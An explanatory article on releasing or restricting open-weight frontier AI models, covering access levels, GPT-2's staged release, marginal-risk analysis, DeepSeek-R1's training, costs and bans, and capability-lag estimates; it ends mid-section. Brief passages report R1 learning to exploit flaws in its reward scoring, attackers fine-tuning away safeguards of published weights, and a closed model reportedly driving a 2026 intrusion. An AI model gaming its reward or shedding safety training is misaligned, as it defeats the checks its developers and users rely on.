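# Open-weight frontier AI models and the risks of releasing or restricting a model

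## Levels of access and the original case for restricting release

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and other people can use it only through a service, if at all. Both kinds include large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued over which models the public should be able to download. Supporters of publication point to cheaper products, independent research and a wider spread of power. Opponents worry that people could use a capable model for fraud, hacking or biological weapons, and that a model cannot be taken back once it is published.

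The case for restriction took shape between 2019 and 2023, when only a few well-funded organisations could build the most capable models.

### What weights are

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's weights as the numerical values that specify how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these values repeatedly to improve the model's performance. GPT-2, the model at the centre of the first big dispute over release, had 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

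Running a model also requires a description of its architecture (how the numbers fit together) and inference code, the program that feeds in a request and carries out the calculation. The weights are the most expensive part to produce. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, cost $10 million to $100 million in 2023, whereas a competent programmer can write inference code or have a chatbot write it. The finished weights usually fit in a file smaller than 256 gigabytes, which people could copy and pass on without leaving a trace.

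People can use a model without having this file. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares hosted use to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The user sends a request to the provider's server and gets an answer. The provider can read the request, refuse it or close the account. Someone who has the weights can run a private copy and train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) without anyone's permission.

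### Six levels of access

Several levels of access lie between a secret model and a public one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels. The table gives a current example of each. The examples for the fully closed, staged and downloadable levels appear in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of release decisions.

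| Level | What outsiders can obtain or do | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | IM1, a research model that OpenAI keeps for internal use |
| Gradual or staged | More as time passes, such as a small version before a large one, or a service before the weights | Kimi K3: hosted service on 16 July 2026, weights eleven days later |
| Hosted | Type requests into an app or website and read the answers | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
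| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own programs through a programming interface (API), and sometimes fine-tune the model remotely | Anthropic's Claude Opus models |
| Downloadable | Copy the weights and run them, without the training data or some other components | OpenAI's gpt-oss, published in 2025 |
| Fully open | Obtain everything: weights, training data, code and documentation | The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models |

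The levels do not quite form a single scale, because staged release moves a model through the others over time. Kimi K3, for example, was a hosted model for eleven days and has been downloadable since. At both the hosted and API levels, the model stays on the provider's servers, and "hosted access" in the broad sense covers both. They differ in how much an outsider can find out. Researchers with API access to GPT-3 worked out the sizes of its versions, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

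Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only approved users, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating works poorly for downloads. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case in 2023, and Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked within a week. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

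Wider access to a model makes outside audits and research easier but control harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, tried to specify how risks change with access in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, using working groups, interviews and a survey of AI laboratories and researchers. It concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with access, while the risk of reinforcing social bias rises and falls from one level of access to the next. These are expert judgements, not measurements of harm, but they suggest that greater openness does not necessarily increase every risk.

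### Open-weight and open-source

People often call any downloadable model "open-source", but many don't meet the definition that software developers have used since 1998. That definition sets ten criteria, including free access to the source code, permission to make derived works and no discrimination between users or fields of use. Meta described Llama 2 as open-source, yet its licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on the model's outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, called the label false and misleading.

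"Open-weight" is a narrower claim, meaning only that the public can download the parameters, whatever the licence terms and whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Researchers need the data to trace a bias to its origin or to check whether test questions slipped into the training material. The difference matters much less for misuse, because a criminal can work with the weights alone and will ignore the licence. For that reason, Seger and colleagues set licences aside and call any model "open-source" if its architecture and weights are public, so their argument is about open-weight models in the sense used here.

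### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, though it usually took a few tries to get a good one. The company published a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right.

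OpenAI then released three larger versions. The first, with 355 million parameters, came out in May, when OpenAI named the approach "staged release". A 774-million-parameter version followed in August. The full model came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, and drew headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

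OpenAI wanted the intervals between releases so that it could see what people did with a small model before publishing a bigger one, researchers could work on detecting machine-written text, and the public could get used to trusting text less. Four research institutions studied the unreleased versions under agreement. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the 355-million model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which was not enough to rely on by itself.

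The company also watched public forums for signs of misuse and found some discussion but no working tools. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman (who later drew up the six levels), Brundage and colleagues (2019) warn that such monitoring reveals little about states and skilled criminal groups. It also reveals little about whether the delay helped, since nine months with little visible misuse would be expected both if staging had worked and if GPT-2 had never been much use to fraudsters.

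The episode does show how quickly others caught up. In February, OpenAI had conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy but decided against publishing it after discussions with other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs, partly to show that replication was possible. Other organisations had released larger models before November, when OpenAI completed its release schedule mainly to give the field a full test case. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what other laboratories publish, and reported that OpenAI had mostly failed to find out how far the replication efforts had progressed.

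### Structured access

Shevlane thought OpenAI had used the wrong method when it published some files and held back others. This selective disclosure suits facts, such as a patient's records, better than tools, because anyone with enough information to use a dual-use tool can also use it for harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model as published, but anyone who found replacement code online had the complete chatbot.

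Shevlane calls the alternative "structured access", in which people use the model without receiving a copy. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, either through the model's design or through procedures such as vetting, usage rules and request limits. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building another like it. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI allowed some uses outright, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could also change the rules later or cut off customers who broke them.

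Shevlane accepts the objection that restricting access in this way gives power to the developer, and proposes that governments or independent bodies set the terms of access. He adds that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it, so wide availability and democratic control can conflict. These points answer part of the objection, but they do not help a researcher or a small company that a provider turns away before any such body exists.

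### The 2023 case against unrestricted release

Seger and colleagues applied the argument to models more capable than any that existed at the time. They expected that some future models could help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and asked whether publishing those models would help defenders more than attackers.

Publishing the code of ordinary software generally makes it safer, because many people can inspect it, find flaws and write patches, which users then install. The paper gives several reasons to expect the opposite with highly capable models. Attackers can remove a published model's safeguards and may be able to add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. Flaws in a model's behaviour take more time and money to study than software bugs, and often have no simple fix. When a fix does exist, nobody can make people with old copies adopt it, and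 those with bad intentions have good reason not to.

Much of the paper concerns what society would lose if model releases were restricted, and whether it could get the same benefits another way. Safety researchers could receive deeper access through special APIs, vetted partners could download the weights, and citizens' assemblies could have a say in release decisions. The paper acknowledges that these substitutes have shortcomings. For example, a developer swamped with requests may favour researchers it already knows. The paper also questions the larger claims for openness, since publishing weights does not provide the computing power, data and staff needed to build the next model.

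They conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but may become safe to publish once defences improve. They do not claim that any model of 2023 was too risky to publish. They chose the phrase "highly capable" over "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen behind it can still be dangerous.

### Four shared assumptions

OpenAI's staged release, Shevlane's structured access and the argument of Seger and colleagues differ in method but depend on the same four factual assumptions.

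One assumption is that no equal model will soon be available elsewhere. OpenAI assumed this only for the short term. Seger and colleagues supported it more strongly by observing that few actors other than large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford to train a frontier model. They also reported that training costs were falling, which weakens the assumption. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model cost about $450,000.

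Another assumption is that the developer can watch how people use the model, and so notice a spammer or inspect the examples that a customer submits for fine-tuning. A closely related assumption is that the developer can withdraw access when something goes wrong. Both hold for hosted models but no longer hold once the weights are public.

The last is that delay lets others prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports OpenAI's hope that delaying GPT-2's release would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Seger and colleagues rely on the same idea when they expect a withheld model to become safe to publish later.

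The absence of an equal model elsewhere matters more than the other three. A provider can keep monitoring its service and closing accounts whatever its rivals do, but a ban has little effect on a user who can download an equally good model. Restricting release also delays access only until someone else publishes such a model.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built their method around this point. They define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which such models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. In the simplest terms it is a subtraction:

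marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If a model can explain how a dangerous pathogen spreads, and an encyclopaedia explains it equally well, the explanation adds nothing to the risk, however alarming it looks in a test. To estimate the difference for a given kind of misuse, the authors propose six steps. They work through them for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software:

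1. Identify the threat and who is behind it. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Skilled attackers already had automated tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program malformed input until it fails.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own systems, protect them in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
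4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded at this with an open-weight model. They doubted, besides, that the provider of a closed model could reliably tell an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's.
5. Ask how easily defenders could meet the added risk. Language models also improve fuzzers and help to explain malware, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
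6. State the assumptions. The analysis supposes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models will not upset the balance between attack and defence.

They judged the marginal risk to be low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Fine-tuned open-weight image generators let people with no special skill make such images of a chosen person on a laptop or even a phone, and there were already documented victims. Released weights cannot be recalled in either case, but the risks differ, so assessing one misuse is not enough to judge open release as a whole.

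Assessments of the risk added by open weights also go out of date quickly. The finding on vulnerability detection is based on models from early 2024 and depends on the assumption that better models would not change the balance. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigators named IM1 as the main driver of a 2026 intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because IM1 is a closed model, the incident does not measure what open weights add, but it does show that the capabilities being assessed had moved far beyond those of 2024.

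When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this made the studies insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not make them wrong. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

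A harder problem is that the baseline rises with each release. Once a developer publishes a capable model, its risk becomes part of the existing risk, so the next model of similar strength appears to add almost none. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases can compound into a large total even if each looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, it would end up 63% higher.

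Seger and colleagues ask whether a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model remains dangerous even if a rival has published an equal one. Kapoor and colleagues ask what a particular release changes, so their answer can change overnight when a rival publishes its model. As long as the leading developers kept their best models closed, the two questions mostly led to the same decision. That changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1. When anyone can download an equal or nearly equal model, a developer that withholds its own has to know which of the four assumptions still hold: whether the remaining gap in capability matters, whom monitoring and withdrawal still restrain, and how much time a delay gains.

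## What DeepSeek-R1 made available and what it cost

DeepSeek, a start-up based in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers a question. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with a preview of o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December. People could use o1 only through a hosted service.

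### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1's weights with six smaller models and a paper explaining the training, and opened hosted access the same day. The weights came under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. DeepSeek dropped the licence it had written for earlier models because developers found non-standard terms harder to work with, according to the press release translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. The company also changed its terms of service to let customers train other models on R1's output, a use that Meta's licence had forbidden for Llama 2's output.

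R1's users could read the whole chain of thought, whereas OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists three reasons for hiding the rest, which are competitive advantage, user experience, and the hope of monitoring reasoning that nobody had trained to look acceptable. The competitive concern was serious because reasoning text, which DeepSeek was now giving away, makes good training material. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, observed that DeepSeek needed a fairly small set of such examples to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

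DeepSeek kept its training data private, so R1 is open-weight but not fully open. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) notes the missing data but describes DeepSeek's account of the training as more detailed than usual. By the end of January, Hugging Face had begun a project to rebuild the missing data and code.

### How DeepSeek made R1

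R1 started from V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek had published in December 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights on each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas most models use all of them. Most of V3's weights are divided into blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. In each layer built this way, one expert processes every token and the router chooses eight more from another 256. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, on any one token. Running the model requires enough memory for all the weights, but the computation for each token depends mainly on the weights in use.

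DeepSeek first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how this worked. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against tests, and rewarded correct results. It gave a further reward for setting out the working and the answer in the required format. The training then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

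advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring any reward for format), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method takes less computing because it doesn't need a second large model to estimate how well an answer is going.

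DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without examples of good reasoning, but over 10,400 training steps its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its own work. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To turn this into a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it in four stages:

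1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct and readable workings, had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned the base model on the results.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward lowered performance slightly, a price DeepSeek accepted for readable text.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
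4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable questions with general requests. Other models scored the general answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six existing open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. This technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's output so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. According to DeepSeek, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME, against 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini, though o1-mini did better at competitive programming. The smallest scored 28.9%, three times the result of GPT-4o, OpenAI's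 main general-purpose model of 2024. Some enthusiasts ran a distilled model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, at about one token per second.

Other groups could also copy the method without using DeepSeek's weights. Five days after the release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described a similar experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using only 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. This is still far below R1's score, which supports Epoch AI's view that building a strong base model was most of the difficulty.

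### R1 against o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. Later models perform far better than both, but the scores show how close an open-weight model had come to the frontier at that time.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
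| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recalling little-known facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Epoch AI compared R1 and o1 on the eleven measures with scores for both and found o1 ahead on six. Two of those six come from the same programming contest, so the result is effectively a tie. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, since laboratories tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. DeepSeek also took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it could not easily reach OpenAI's API from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, gave a more independent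 result. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

### What the training cost

Newspapers widely repeated that DeepSeek had built its model for under $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which puts V3's training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and prices each hour at $2:

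2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure is what the final training run would have cost on rented chips. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, overheads and the purchase price of DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

Some people suspected that even the narrow figure was too low. Epoch AI checked it by calculating how much computing it takes to train a model of V3's size on 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used. To finish in the hours DeepSeek reported, the chips had to run at about 23% of their theoretical maximum. That rate is unimpressive, so the claim was plausible, and Epoch AI found it more puzzling that the run had cost so much. Meta's Llama 3 70B had taken about twice the computing and performed worse, which Epoch AI attributed to DeepSeek's better methods. Alexandr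 Wang, the founder of Scale AI, said he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips. If so, the company had spent far more than $6 million on hardware, but that would not change the cost of this run.

The $5.576 million also covers only V3. DeepSeek gave no figure for turning V3 into R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, R1 for $82,000 and producing training examples for $10,000. In January, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million. The $294,000 includes only H800 time, so it omits the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with other chips.

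Together, V3's final run and R1's training cost about $5.9 million. *Nature*'s news report, reprinted as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, contrasts this with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost. The $5.9 million omits expenses such as failed experiments, which a company must also pay for if it wants to reach the frontier by itself. A company that follows a published recipe can skip many of those experiments, so the figure is closer to what it would spend, and someone who downloads the weights pays none of these development costs.

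### What a job cost on each model

At launch, DeepSeek charged R1 users $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI lists *o1* at $15 and $60.

Suppose a company wants a model to check 1,000 reports. Each report is 2,000 tokens long, and the model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and conclusions about it.

| | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input: 2 million tokens | $1.10 | $30.00 |
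| Output: 4 million tokens | $8.76 | $240.00 |
| Total | $9.86 | $270.00 |

R1 does the job for about one twenty-seventh of o1's price. Longer or shorter reports would hardly change the ratio, because R1's input and output prices are lower than o1's by almost the same factor. The number of tokens each model needs matters more. If R1 wrote twice as much as o1, the job would cost $18.62, or about a fourteenth of o1's price.

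Epoch AI attributed most of the 27-fold price gap to profit margins rather than to lower running costs for R1. OpenAI charged far more than its costs, while DeepSeek sold close to cost. Epoch AI could not rule out that R1 was also somewhat more efficient. OpenAI could close the gap in margins by cutting prices, and Mercer and colleagues reported in early February that it had already done so twice in recent days.

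### Reactions in early 2025

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. The company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street's history, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. By then, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Investors feared that if good models were this cheap to train, developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Yet DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in its V3 report a month earlier, and R1's own training cost was still unknown. Investors now took the old figure seriously because DeepSeek had a popular app and a model level with o1. AI shares soon recovered.

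Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 "a very good model" and said that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. Asked about publishing weights, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", a phrase that made headlines such as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). In the full answer, which Willison (2025) quotes, Altman presented this as a personal view that some colleagues did not share, and said a new open-source strategy was not OpenAI's highest priority. By April, OpenAI was nevertheless preparing an open model. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason, since business customers also wanted models they could inspect and adapt.

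Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3's low cost fitted a long trend of falling training costs, and that US limits on selling advanced chips to China had become more important. Mercer and colleagues suggested instead that American policy may have unintentionally encouraged Chinese innovation. R1's success does not settle the dispute, because DeepSeek trained it mainly on H800s, which US companies could sell to China until the rules tightened in 2023. It therefore does not show how a Chinese developer would fare without such chips.

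OpenAI suggested on 29 January that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models. If R1 had depended on copied output, OpenAI could have slowed its rivals by guarding its service more closely. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's training data, collected from the web, contained many answers written by those models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out copying but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the method worked well enough without it.

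### Bans on the app

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks. Italy blocked the app nationwide while its privacy regulator investigated how the company handled personal data. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists restrictions on government devices in Taiwan, Australia and South Korea, and instructions to NASA and US Navy staff not to use it. The main worry was that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Researchers had also gained access to more than a million of its users' chat records through a security lapse.

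These measures applied to the hosted service. Someone who ran the weights on a private computer sent no data to DeepSeek, and Mercer and colleagues reported that censorship of topics sensitive to the Chinese government also seemed to disappear. A ban on the app therefore dealt with the privacy problem fairly well. CSIS also feared misuse of the model, which an app ban did nothing to prevent because a criminal could download the weights or use a copy on another company's servers. CSIS proposed banning DeepSeek in the United States under the law Congress had passed against TikTok, but copies of the weights were already on computers around the world.

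### Doubts about R1's importance

Some analysts think people have exaggerated the episode's importance. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", unlike the Chinese models of 2026. DeepSeek's own list of R1's weaknesses helps to explain why. The model could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and it was little better than V3 at software engineering, the kind of work for which companies later paid most. But "no one" is too strong. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found R1 among the best models for balancing cost and ability on tasks such as analysing scientific data. People had also downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025, though that figure includes downloads made out of curiosity and doesn't measure revenue.

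R1 also might not have kept up with o1 on unfamiliar tasks. DeepSeek had trained it intensively on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, the same subjects in which it matched o1. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions from the training data, but acknowledged that paraphrased versions could have remained. Cloutier and colleagues ran their own set of tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard specialist questions. On a scale where the best model of the period scores 100, R1 began 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's preview of o1. This evidence suggests that in January R1 was close to o1 overall but matched it only in some subjects.

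### The four assumptions after R1

R1 most weakened the assumption that no equal model will soon be available elsewhere. It appeared 130 days after the preview of o1 and 34 days after the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. OpenAI had taken 264 days to release GPT-2 in full. V3's final training run also cost less than the $10 million to $100 million that Seger and colleagues had given for a frontier model in 2023, though DeepSeek, with 2,048 advanced chips, was not a typical newcomer. R1 does not seem to have been an exception, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

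OpenAI could still monitor o1's users and withdraw their access. DeepSeek gave up both powers over R1 when it released the weights. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, Guo and colleagues put 1,120 questions on subjects such as crime and self-harm to several models. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them when it ran alone. On DeepSeek's service, a filter searches conversations for certain keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3 for review. This reduced the share to 8.5%, close to o1's 9.0%, though much of the improvement came from refusing more often. The filter does not come with the weights. DeepSeek advised companies that host R1 to build a similar one but could not make them do so, and it acknowledged that fine-tuning could also weaken the safety training inside the model.

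DeepSeek released everything for R1 on one day, so defenders had no time to use the model before attackers could. The release therefore provided no evidence about whether a delay lets others prepare, or how much defenders would have achieved with one.

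## How far downloadable models trail closed ones

R1 came close to o1 within months, but one release cannot show how long closed models usually stay ahead. Researchers measure this gap as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, in large part because they use different tests, dates and closed models.

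### How to calculate a lag

To calculate a lag, choose a score on a test, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, and subtract the dates:

lag = date of the first open-weight model at that level − date of the first closed model at that level

The measured lag depends on which score is used for the comparison. Suppose closed models reached 50 points on a test on 1 January and 60 points on 1 April, while an open-weight model reached 50 on 1 May and none had reached 60 by 1 September. The lag is then four months at 50 points and at least five months at 60.

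| Question | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How late was the open-weight model when it came out? | 1 January to 1 May | 4 months |
| How old is the best level that anyone can download today? | 1 January to 1 September | 8 months |
| How long has the next level gone unmatched? | 1 April to 1 September | 5 months so far |

The best open-weight model trails closed models by four months if the lag is measured to its release, or by eight months if measured to today. At the next level, a score of 60, the lag is five months so far and will grow until someone releases an open-weight model that reaches it. If that happens on 1 December, the lag at that level will be eight months.

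A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model wants to know how long its rivals will take to match it. Nobody can measure this in advance, so people forecast it from past lags. An average of past lags leaves out every capability level that open-weight models have not yet reached, and some of those may take the longest.

### General ability

Epoch AI tracks general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026, it reported that the gap since January had averaged four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

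The difference between three months and four is too small to show a trend. Epoch AI also revised its scores between the two studies, and individual scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the error probably shifts all the scores together, so the ranking is more reliable than the interval suggests, but a lag estimated from one model could still be wrong by months.

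A lag in months also depends on how fast closed models are improving. A downloadable model that is 8 points behind has a lag of four months if closed models gain two points a month, but only two months if they gain four. When progress is rapid, a short lag can therefore correspond to a large difference in ability.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, he looked back from the day the weights became public to the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score.

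| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at its release to 93 days by 3 December, because 29 days had passed. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date. People quote these lags as "three months" for the Chinese leader and "six months" for the American one. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available, scored 368.

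Even two scores from the same company can rank models differently. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1. Willison reported another Artificial Analysis score, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro got 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

Government testers have found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from April 2026, in five subject areas and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI next assessed GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

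CAISI combines its tests with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Under CAISI's method, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. For general ability, these results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves about 91% of them. This method lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests. But a single ability score doesn't show where a model is stronger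 or weaker, and these differences matter a great deal.

### Public and private tests

Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test Z.ai could not have seen. CAISI's scores, in per cent, show how much the result depends on the test.

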